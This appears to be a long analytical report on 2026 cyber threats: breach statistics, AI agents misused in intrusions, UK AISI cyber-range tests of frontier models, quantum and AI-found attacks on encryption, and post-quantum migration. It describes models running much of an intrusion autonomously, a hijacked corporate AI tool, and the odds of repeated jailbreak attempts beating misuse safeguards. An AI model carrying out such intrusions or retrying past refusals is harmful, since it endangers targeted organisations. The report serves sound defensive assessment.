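Mandiant's median of 14 days covers only the time until someone discovers the intruder, whereas IBM's average of 247 days also includes the time needed to contain the breach (183 days to find it and 64 to contain it). A few very long intrusions can also raise an average far above the median. If four intrusions last 10 days and a fifth lasts 1,000, the median is 10 days and the average is 208.

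Many of Mandiant's cases are ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. In 44% of those cases, the attackers themselves told the victim about the attack, so it was discovered quickly. Espionage goes undetected for longer because spies want to stay hidden, and the median time before detection in those cases was 122 days. Mandiant thinks spies and North Korean workers hired under false identities largely explain why the overall median rose from 11 days to 14.

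Cooperation between criminals, not AI, explains another of Mandiant's figures, the time a gang takes to hand its access to a second gang after breaking into a network. This typically took more than eight hours in 2022, but by 2025 the median was 22 seconds. According to Kutscher, the gangs now work together directly, and the one that breaks in installs its partner's software straight away. That leaves defenders less time to respond to a minor alert.

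Verizon's data show the clearest signs of strain. The US government keeps a list of security flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had 50% more of them to fix. At these rates, a hospital with 100 such flaws in the first year and 150 in the second would have fixed 38 and then 39, leaving 62 not completely fixed in the first year and 111 in the second.

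Most of the rise in AI-assisted searches for flaws came after the period that Verizon studied, as Help Net Security points out, so defenders were already struggling with the volume of flaws before AI added much to it. Verizon's press release, however, says that AI has cut the time available to defenders "from months to mere hours". Kutscher reports that attackers now exploit a flaw an average of seven days before a fix exists, so faster updates would not have prevented some of these attacks.

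### Three cases

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude Code agent to break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues describe the agent as an autonomous operator that carried out many stages of the attack, from surveying networks to deciding what data to collect. It used 30 recognised techniques, about the same number as dozens of attackers Anthropic rated as medium risk. The campaign stood out because the agent linked so much of the work together by itself.

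The case shows that AI could run a large part of a real intrusion by late 2025, before the survey was published, but it can't show how common such campaigns are. Anthropic found this one because the attackers used its service, and it chose to publicise an unusually serious example.

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November 2026. According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered the same month, the hackers' preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

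The tool was one of Binance's own. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new part of the attack, and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI. If he is right, the theft supports Thales's warning about trusted AI systems more than its warnings about attackers using AI.

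Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Google disrupted a campaign that used an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and calls it the first of its kind. The exploit was more novel than the copies of familiar malware that dominated Verizon's data.

### What the AI Security Institute tested

Case reports do not establish how much the human attackers contributed. In a controlled test, researchers can give a model a goal and access to a network, then let it work without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run several such tests on simulated company networks.

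AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test from April 2026 in which AI models attacked a network called "The Last Ones". The full attack took 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

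AISI had put weaknesses in that network for the models to find, and there were no defenders or defensive tools. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

The December test came closer to answering that. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated computer for administrators and automatic protection on its machines. The models had to gain administrative control of the research area, and nobody had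 planted a way in.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |

All three models come from OpenAI. An unrelated technical fault cut short one run of GPT-6 Astra. Even with only 12 runs, the result is strong evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate below about 74% would be very unlikely to succeed every time.

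AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The jump from complete failure to complete success probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because a modest improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long attack. An attack fails if any essential step fails. If a model has a 90% chance of success at each of 32 steps and can't retry, it will finish the whole attack only about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 72% of the time.

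Tests by the security company Irregular support this reading. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the newer GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

### From the test network to a real one

AISI's December test was easier than a real attack in several ways:

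- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.
- Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts.
- One of the built-in Windows protections for passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords.

AISI itself described the resulting position as one of "assumed compromise", as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports. The test therefore shows what the models could do after getting a foothold, and says little about whether they could get one. (Mathur also calls the network weakly defended, but that description fits the April network.)

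Other differences made the test harder than many real attacks. Zero Energy had no staff to deceive and no forgotten old servers of the kind hospitals accumulate. The models had no human help and no internet connection. AISI thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

The safeguards hinder criminals, though imperfectly. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. But OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so an attacker may not get ten tries. A full intrusion also requires many forbidden answers.

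Those protections matter less once anyone can download and modify equally capable models. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects this to happen during 2027, because AISI has found that downloadable, or "open-weight", models are four to six months behind the best ones. In 2025, AISI had put the gap at six to ten months.

Haigh warned that the December result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

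Epoch AI, a research group, notes sceptics' reasonable point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. An ability shown in a laboratory may take time to affect breach records, since criminals need access, a reason to change their methods and a way to profit. But Verizon's and Mandiant's latest cases are from 2025, so their data couldn't show the effects of models released in 2026.

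The Thales survey also predates Mythos Preview. Its respondents had answered by 25 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and the Thales survey, published in February 2026, is only slightly newer.

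For IBM's follow-up study in May 2026, Ponemon went back to the organisations in the original study, and 456 of the 602 replied. Of these, 356 had heard about the most advanced models. IBM reports that 85% planned to spend more on security after learning what such models could do, compared with 64% in the original study who planned to do so after their own breach. The groups may not match exactly, but a Thales survey conducted today would probably find more concern about attackers' use of AI.

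### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Paul Chichester of the NCSC told Expert Insights that the British government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes a programme to apply advanced models to cyber defence across the public sector.

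The figures for benefits are less certain. In IBM's study, breaches cost $1.93 million less on average and ended 65 days sooner at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security than at those that used neither. The extensive users may also have had larger security teams and newer systems, which would shorten breaches anyway. IBM sells security software that uses AI, and its comparison doesn't separate AI from ordinary automation.

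Half of the organisations in IBM's study had AI agents to hunt for intruders or respond to them, but only 18% used agents to find and manage software flaws, the problem that Verizon's figures show most clearly. Each flaw that AI discovers leads to another update, which a hospital, for example, has to test and install on machines that doctors are using. The NCSC now advises organisations to install security updates within hours, but the typical organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

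## How soon encryption could be broken, by quantum computers or by AI

Steele writes that some estimates put Q-Day as early as 2030. She also cites a preprint, according to which 10,000 qubits are enough to run Shor's algorithm against the kinds of keys organisations use today. She doesn't say how long such a machine would take to break a key, which matters as much as its size.

### How Shor's algorithm finds a private key

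Breaking RSA comes down to finding the period r with which the remainders repeat. In the example of N = 15 and a = 7, where r is 4, a quantum computer would find it like this:

1. It puts a group of qubits into a superposition of many exponents, here 0 to 15.
2. In a second group, it computes the remainder for all of these exponents at once. This takes a long chain of multiplications, one for each qubit in the first group, and accounts for most of the work.
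3. It measures the second group and gets one remainder at random. If the result is 4, the first group keeps only the exponents that give 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14. They are r apart, but measuring them now would give just one of them and not the spacing.
4. It applies the quantum Fourier transform, an operation in which the possible results interfere like waves. Most of them cancel, leaving only the multiples of 16/r: 0, 4, 8 and 12.
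5. It measures the first group, and an ordinary computer works out r. Both 4/16 = 1/4 and 12/16 = 3/4 have the denominator 4, which is r. A result of 0 or 8 does not give the right period, so the machine has to start again.

For an elliptic curve, the pattern runs in two directions. The attacker knows the fixed point G and the public key Q = kG, where k is the private key. The quantum computer calculates aG + bQ for all pairs of numbers a and b. This equals (a + bk)G, so raising b by 1 and lowering a by k leaves the point unchanged. If k is 3, the pairs (10, 0), (7, 1) and (4, 2) all give the same point. Interference reveals the slope of this pattern, which gives k.

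On an ordinary computer, a 256-bit elliptic-curve key is about as hard to break as a 3,072-bit RSA key, according to the US guidance that *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) cites. On a quantum computer, the elliptic-curve key is easier to break than even a 2,048-bit RSA key, because the numbers involved are much shorter. Quantum computers will therefore probably break elliptic-curve keys before RSA keys.

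### Why error correction decides the size of the machine

Researchers usually measure the work in a quantum attack by counting Toffoli gates, operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1. The attacks need tens of millions to billions of these gates. Most estimates assume hardware on which about one operation in a thousand goes wrong, so the chance of completing 5,000 operations without an error is below 1%.

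An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing it three times and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of flipping, the vote goes wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it goes wrong about once in 100 million. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so quantum error correction spreads one logical qubit across many physical qubits and repeatedly checks whether groups of them agree, without reading the data. The checks also introduce errors, and adding qubits helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold.

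This overhead makes up most of the machine. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, says that superconducting chips, where each qubit connects only to its neighbours, typically need about a thousand physical qubits per logical qubit. Machines that hold single atoms in laser beams can move them and connect distant pairs, which allows much denser codes. In the preprint that Steele cites, three or four atoms per logical qubit are enough.

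### Estimates since 2019

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that a quantum computer with 20 million physical qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, reduced the estimate to under a million qubits and under a week, with the same assumptions about the hardware. He replaced arithmetic on very long numbers with approximate arithmetic on short ones, and packed idle logical qubits more tightly. Much of the reduction in qubits came from allowing a longer running time. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million.

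Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google, estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that an attack using 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates could break the 256-bit elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. On superconducting hardware, the attack would take minutes and need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits.

The preprint that Steele calls "Caltech-led" is *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026). All nine authors list the start-up Oratomic as an affiliation, and five also list Caltech. They took Google's gate counts and calculated how a machine with atoms as qubits could run that many gates.

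| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Time per round of error checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours | 1 microsecond |
| Gidney | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 1 million | Under a week | 1 microsecond |
| Babbush and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Superconducting speeds |
| Cain and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 11,961 | 264 days | 1 millisecond |
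| Cain and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | About 26,000 | 10 days | 1 millisecond |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA, 2,048 bits | About 102,000 | 97 days | 1 millisecond |

A machine with the headline figure of 10,000 qubits would be slow. In the smallest design, with 9,739 atoms, each Toffoli gate takes about 0.86 seconds by the paper's formula, so 90 million of them would take about two and a half years. Machines of 11,000 to 14,000 atoms would need decades to break 2,048-bit RSA. The two faster designs in the table depend on running many gates in parallel, and Cain and colleagues call those estimates preliminary. The estimates also assume one-millisecond rounds, while rounds in a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds. At three milliseconds, the 264 days would become more than two years.

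Google's researchers withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers. They released a zero-knowledge proof instead, which lets outsiders confirm that such circuits exist without seeing them. By June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) had openly described circuits with about 1.5% more qubits and slightly fewer gates than Google's. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), a November preprint, cites a newer result of 24.9 to 28.2 million gates, well under half of Google's gate count.

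Estimates with a complete formal proof are much higher. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that 2,330 logical qubits and 126 billion Toffoli gates can break P-256, a curve widely used on the web, with a success rate of at least two in three. That is 1,400 times as many gates as in Google's 90-million-gate circuit. The optimised circuits suggest that the attack could work with far fewer gates than the proof uses.

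### The machines of late 2026

Quantinuum, an American company, has the best logical qubit. Its 98-qubit Helios machine uses electrically charged atoms. In October, Helios stored quantum information with about five errors per million rounds of checking, compared with 772 for Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. Each logical qubit used up to 37 physical ones.

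An error rate of five in a million is still far too high for Shor's algorithm. With 1,200 logical qubits of this quality, an error would occur about every 170 rounds, and the 264-day attack takes about 23 billion rounds. The record also applies only to stored information. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* reports that Helios made about seven errors per 100,000 simple operations between two logical qubits.

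However, errors fell about twelvefold each time the team moved to the next larger code, as they should when error correction works. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. Google's smaller circuit uses 12 times as many logical qubits. Quantinuum plans to have its first universal error-corrected computer ready by 2029.

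Other machines have more logical qubits, but of lower quality. IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago ran a calculation on 70 such qubits in July, using 468 operations called T gates. A Toffoli gate takes roughly four to seven T gates, so the calculation was equivalent to about a hundred Toffoli gates, around a millionth of what the attack on elliptic curves needs.

Atomic machines are the closest to the required size. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms at once, but without computing with them. They have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500. Going from there to 12,000 working atoms would take a twenty-fold increase, and the machine would also have to run for most of a year.

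### Forecasts of Q-Day

Until the two papers of March 2026, typical forecasts put Q-Day in 2035 or later, according to Cloudflare. The Quantum Threat Timeline Report, an earlier expert survey, estimated a 19–34% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2034. Google then set a deadline of 2029 for replacing its encryption. Cloudflare chose the same year and inferred that Google was worried about a Q-Day as soon as 2030. The technology chief of IBM's Quantum Safe business said he could not rule out attacks on a few valuable targets as early as 2029.

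These dates are for cautious planning. A company that can't rule out an attack in 2029 may still think it unlikely, and Steele's "as early as 2030" is also the early end of a range. But forecasting is hard because the effects of progress in hardware, error correction and algorithms multiply. If the number of available qubits grows tenfold while the number required falls tenfold, the ratio of required to available qubits falls a hundredfold. According to Cain and colleagues, the number required has fallen by a factor of about 100,000 in two decades.

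Outsiders may also see less of this progress in future. Cloudflare quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who warned in late 2025 that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates. Google's decision to keep its circuits secret came a few months later.

### The sceptics

Peter Gutmann, a computer security researcher at the University of Auckland, thinks the threat is overblown. His mocking paper with Stephan Neuhaus, *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* (2025), matches the published records of quantum factoring with an old home computer, an abacus and a dog. In a mailing-list post, *Has quantum cryptanalysis actually achieved anything?* (2025), Gutmann accepts only the factorings of 15 and 21 as free of tricks. He adds that even these used a simplified version of Shor's algorithm that requires knowing the answer in advance,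 so by his standard no quantum factoring so far has been genuine.

Neuhaus also argues that attention to such records diverts resources from existing security problems, according to ZHAW, the Swiss university where he works. Gutmann's slides, *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, compare quantum cryptanalysis to the Schwerer Gustav, a 1,350-ton German railway gun from the Second World War that needed thousands of men and its own trains.

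*Bollocks* (2025), a post on the blog RDV Live from Tokyo, replies that Gutmann is right about priorities and technically right about the present, but disputes his view of progress. Cloudflare also considers factoring records a poor guide. Without good logical qubits, a machine can't run Shor's algorithm long enough to factor anything interesting, so the records can stay near zero while the hardware improves, and could then rise quickly. The algorithm's work grows with roughly the cube of a number's length, so a 2,048-bit number, which is eight times as long as a 256-bit one, takes only about 512 times as much work to factor. Organisations that wait for an impressive record may have little time left to act.

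The point about priorities is stronger. Judging by Verizon's and Mandiant's breach records, the hospital would stop more attacks in 2027 by updating its servers promptly than by installing ML-KEM, though prompt updates would do nothing against HNDL.

### Mosca's rule

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation has time to wait. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the years it needs to replace its encryption, and z the years until Q-Day. The data is at risk if

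x + y > z.

The sum x + y is how long the last data sent under the old encryption must stay secret, counted from today. If the hospital starts at the end of 2026 and needs five years, the results are very different for its patient records and for a supply contract whose terms are confidential for one year:

| | Years secret (x) | Years to migrate (y) | x + y | At risk if Q-Day comes before the end of |
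|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 30 | 5 | 35 | 2061 |
| One-year contract | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2032 |

The dispute over the date hardly matters for the patient records, because attackers could read records that should still be private whether Q-Day comes in 2030 or 2045. If it comes at the end of 2035, a record sent today would be exposed for the last 21 years of the period in which it should stay private.

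The contract is safe if Q-Day comes in 2035, but not if it comes at the end of 2030, which would make z 4. If the hospital could replace the encryption on its contracts in two years, x + y would be 3 and the contracts would be safe in both cases. It makes sense to migrate the systems with long-lived secrets first.

For the signatures on logins and software updates, x is close to zero, so under the rule the hospital only has to finish migrating before Q-Day.

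### Is anyone harvesting?

Although 61% of Thales respondents named HNDL as a concern, there is very little public evidence that it is happening. Press coverage of Patrice Caine's statement about state actors cites no documented case, and Cloudflare explains how such an attack would work without identifying one that took place. The closest evidence comes from documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which included rules that let the US National Security Agency keep encrypted communications it had collected for as long as it needed to try to break them. The rules show that a capable spy agency had a reason and permission to store such data, but not that anyone is building an archive for a quantum computer.

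The lack of documented "harvest now, decrypt later" (HNDL) attacks is weak evidence against them, since victims would not notice the copying. Planning for such attacks is reasonable when the data is valuable to a foreign government and must stay secret for decades. For most ordinary business traffic, an attacker would have to store huge amounts of data for years without knowing which parts were worth reading.

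The speed of the first machines will also limit what attackers can read. Most modern web connections create a new key for each session, so an attacker would have to break each recorded session separately. A machine that needs 264 days per key could open one or two sessions a year. Cloudflare expects the owners of such slow machines to go after long-lived keys, such as those that sign software updates, because breaking one provides lasting access. A machine that needs only minutes per key would make reading old traffic attractive, and a spy agency might do only that to stay unnoticed.

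### What AI has broken on ordinary computers

None of this requires AI, but in 2026 AI models began to improve attacks that run on ordinary computers. This risk to encryption does not depend on Q-Day, and the published results of the Thales survey include no question about it.

The clearest case is HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It had passed two rounds of review at NIST and was one of nine candidates in the third. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. A researcher who was not an expert in lattices gave the model occasional guidance, mostly on project management.

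HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. Two mathematicians, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker search one with about half as many dimensions. They did not know of a usable symmetry in HAWK. Mythos Preview found one. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) gives the estimated work for each version:

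| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a test size) | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The attack on HAWK-256 now needs 67 million times less computation and takes just under four hours on a 96-core server. The two sizes meant for real use remain impractical to break. Anthropic says the attack cuts the key strength in half, which slightly overstates the result, since the exponents fell by 28% to 41%. The attack still led HAWK's developers to withdraw its candidacy, because doubling the key size would have made it less efficient than its rivals, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*.

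The result is easy to check, because anyone can run Anthropic's code, recover a key and sign a message with it. NIST's process exists to find such flaws, and people had broken other candidates without AI, including SIKE, which took an hour on a laptop. The HAWK case differs in that a model found, in a few days, a flaw that experts had missed for two years.

The results on AES are less dramatic. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster by removing a step in which the attacker had to guess one of 256 values. But the attack requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a million years at a billion billion messages a second.

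Mythos Preview took about a week to find this result, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The model also produced practical attacks on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, and on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, another cipher. The full versions of all three ciphers remain unbroken.

### The RSA records

In September 2026, AI agents also helped factor the largest RSA numbers yet. The previous record, from 2020, was an 829-bit number that took computing time equal to 2,700 years on a single processor core, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 with help from the company's Devin agents. About two weeks later, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, as Freedom Bunker's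 *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reports.

Lu used the number field sieve, the best known method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers. To factor a number N, the method looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder after division by N. For N = 77, both 9² = 81 and 2² = 4 leave the remainder 4, and 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 + 2 = 11 are the two factors. For RSA-260, the computers had to collect 8.3 billion distinct relations between numbers and then solve a system of equations with about 656 million rows. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the total at 4,900 days of work for one graphics chip, or about $414,000. The agents helped to write and tune the software. The search for relations became about ten times cheaper, but the agents did not find a new method.

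The work that the sieve needs grows roughly as

exp[(64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. The expression in square brackets is about 56.7 for an 896-bit number and 81.0 for a 2,048-bit number. The difference is 24.3, and e^24.3 is about 35 billion, so a 2,048-bit key is roughly 35 billion times harder to break than RSA-896. The formula leaves out a correction that matters somewhat at these sizes, but the scale is clear. At the cost of Lu's calculation, a million graphics chips would need about 1.2 million years.

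A new algorithm could close a gap like that, though better engineering can't. In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had such an algorithm. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that they started with a blog comment by Aaronson about talk of a fast factoring algorithm at OpenAI or Anthropic. He later struck out the comment and asked people not to treat it as confirmation. Elon Musk said he had heard the rumour from several people, and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency began a review. No company has announced such an algorithm.

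In September, researchers in San Diego and at the French institute Inria showed how to forge RSA signatures without factoring, by sending a device a huge number of chosen values and studying its answers. For 1,024-bit keys, the attack cuts the work from about 2^80 operations to 2^65, and the team carried it out. For 2,048-bit keys, it cuts the work from 2^112 to 2^90, which is still impractical. The researchers tested the attack on Thales's Luna hardware security modules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*.

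This attack works only on "raw" RSA, in which the device signs whatever number it receives. Common signature schemes first add padding, extra data in a fixed format, and the researchers consider the attack impractical against them. Some privacy services and interfaces to security modules do allow raw RSA. If the hospital has such a module, it should check whether the module allows raw RSA and who can send it requests.

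The team did all of this without AI. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that team member Nadia Heninger said AI and graphics chips would "almost certainly" make the attack cheaper. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that within weeks, agents from Google DeepMind, working with researchers from the same two institutions, improved the best attack on 1,024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600. They also found that padding gives no protection when the attacker controls about half or more of the block the device signs. Keys of 2,048 bits and above are unaffected.

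### The attack on the new standards

The rumoured announcement came on 30 November, when Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, not RSA. An unreleased Claude model had found the attack. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) explains that the new method is much slower than known attacks at the sizes people use, and overtakes them only at far larger sizes.

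A panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, examined the work. It found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be nowhere near enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. Breaking one of today's elliptic-curve keys takes around 2^26 Toffoli gates. An attacker with a quantum computer would therefore do far better to attack a hospital that had not yet replaced its encryption, and the group advises organisations to continue migrating.

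The new attack is more worrying in the longer term because it exploits the structure of the lattices used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These lattices have a repeating pattern that makes the keys shorter and the arithmetic faster. Anthropic calls the attack "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future", as The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports, while its other three papers increased its confidence in lattices without such a pattern. The review group expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether those improvements will ever make it practical.

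IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that work without a quantum computer. The attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The computation they require grows slightly more slowly than exponentially.

On 31 July, the computer scientist Daniel Simon released a draft of a quantum algorithm that would have seriously damaged confidence in lattice methods if it had worked. According to Keyfactor, other researchers proved about two weeks later that his approach could not work.

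For systems in use today, the results of 2026 come to this:

| Result | Where it was found | Deployed systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Ordinary computer, AI | None, as nobody had deployed it |
| Seven rounds of AES-128 | Ordinary computer, AI | None |
| Factoring of 862 and 896 bits | Ordinary computer, AI-assisted | Only obsolete RSA keys of about that length or shorter |
| Forging raw RSA signatures | Ordinary computer, later improved by AI | Some devices and services that allow raw RSA, mainly with 1,024-bit keys |
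| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Theory for a quantum computer, AI | None at the sizes in use |

### "Post-quantum is not post-AI"

In October, at the Assises de la cybersécurité conference in Monaco, Thales argued that an algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers may be broken by an AI model long before any such computer exists. *En cryptographie, « post-quantique n'est pas post-IA »* (2026), Le Fil IA's AI-written summary of a French news article, reports the argument and Thales's slogan for it, that post-quantum does not mean post-AI.

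HAWK supports the argument well, but the RSA records, which Thales also cited, do not, because RSA was never meant to resist quantum computers and the factoring used a known method. Still, this evidence links AI and quantum risk more concretely than the survey's finding that 98% of respondents were considering how the two affect each other. An organisation that replaces RSA with a single new method depends on no person or AI model finding a flaw in it.

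Crypto-agility is one response. A crypto-agile hospital that had used HAWK to sign its internal software updates could have switched to another method soon after the announcement in July. But agility helps only after someone has announced a flaw. It would not protect data that the hospital had already sent, and an attacker who found the flaw first might keep it secret. Hybrid encryption offers some protection in these cases. The two machines agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mix both into the key for AES. An attacker who has recorded the exchange must break both methods to get that key. Cloudflare reports that it already uses such a hybrid in one of its network encryption products.

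The choice of partners matters. NIST has selected HQC, which rests on different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM:

| What attackers can break | ML-KEM alone | ML-KEM with an elliptic curve | ML-KEM with HQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves only | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| ML-KEM only | Exposed | Protected | Protected |
| Elliptic curves and ML-KEM | Exposed | Exposed | Protected |

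The usual hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve therefore gives good protection against a flaw in ML-KEM until Q-Day. After that, only ML-KEM would protect the data, including anything attackers had recorded earlier. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the review group recommends hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics, and the highest security level each application can support. The group also wants NIST to standardise more varied methods, even if they are less efficient.

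Some people would prefer to use ML-KEM on its own, without a second algorithm alongside it. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) objected in June that this would remove a widely deployed safeguard that adds little overhead. It quoted ML-KEM's designers as saying that the best known attacks did not use the structure in its lattices. That is still true at the sizes in use, but five months later Claude had found an attack that does use the structure. Traffic that the hospital sends today may have to stay secret until 2056.

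## How far organisations have moved to post-quantum encryption

In the Thales survey, 59% of respondents planned to test post-quantum cryptography (PQC) within about two years. Other surveys from 2026 asked how much organisations had already done, and Cloudflare measures which encryption methods computers on its network use.

### What other surveys asked and found

The most detailed of these surveys is Entrust's *2026 Global State of Post-Quantum and Cryptographic Security Trends* (2026), for which the Ponemon Institute questioned IT and security staff in six countries and regions. Utimaco (2026), which makes hardware security modules, hired 451 Research, which also conducted the Thales survey, to question 250 large American companies. Bain's *Execs Aren’t Prepared for the Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Risks They Know Are Coming* (2026) briefly summarises the consultancy's own research.

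The trade press covered three more surveys. *Enterprises Struggle to Prepare for AI and Quantum Threats, PwC Says* (Townsend, 2026) reports on one by the consulting and accounting firm PwC. *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one by Axiad, which sells software for managing login credentials. *Security leaders brace for an overhaul of public key infrastructure* (Woollacott, 2026) covers one by Sectigo, which issues digital certificates.

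| Sponsor, 2026 | Respondents | What they reported | Share | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectigo, October | IT and security leaders | Have a budget for quantum readiness over the next year | 83% | Certificates |
| Thales, February | 3,120 in 20 countries | Plan to prototype or evaluate PQC within 18 to 24 months | 59% | Encryption hardware and software |
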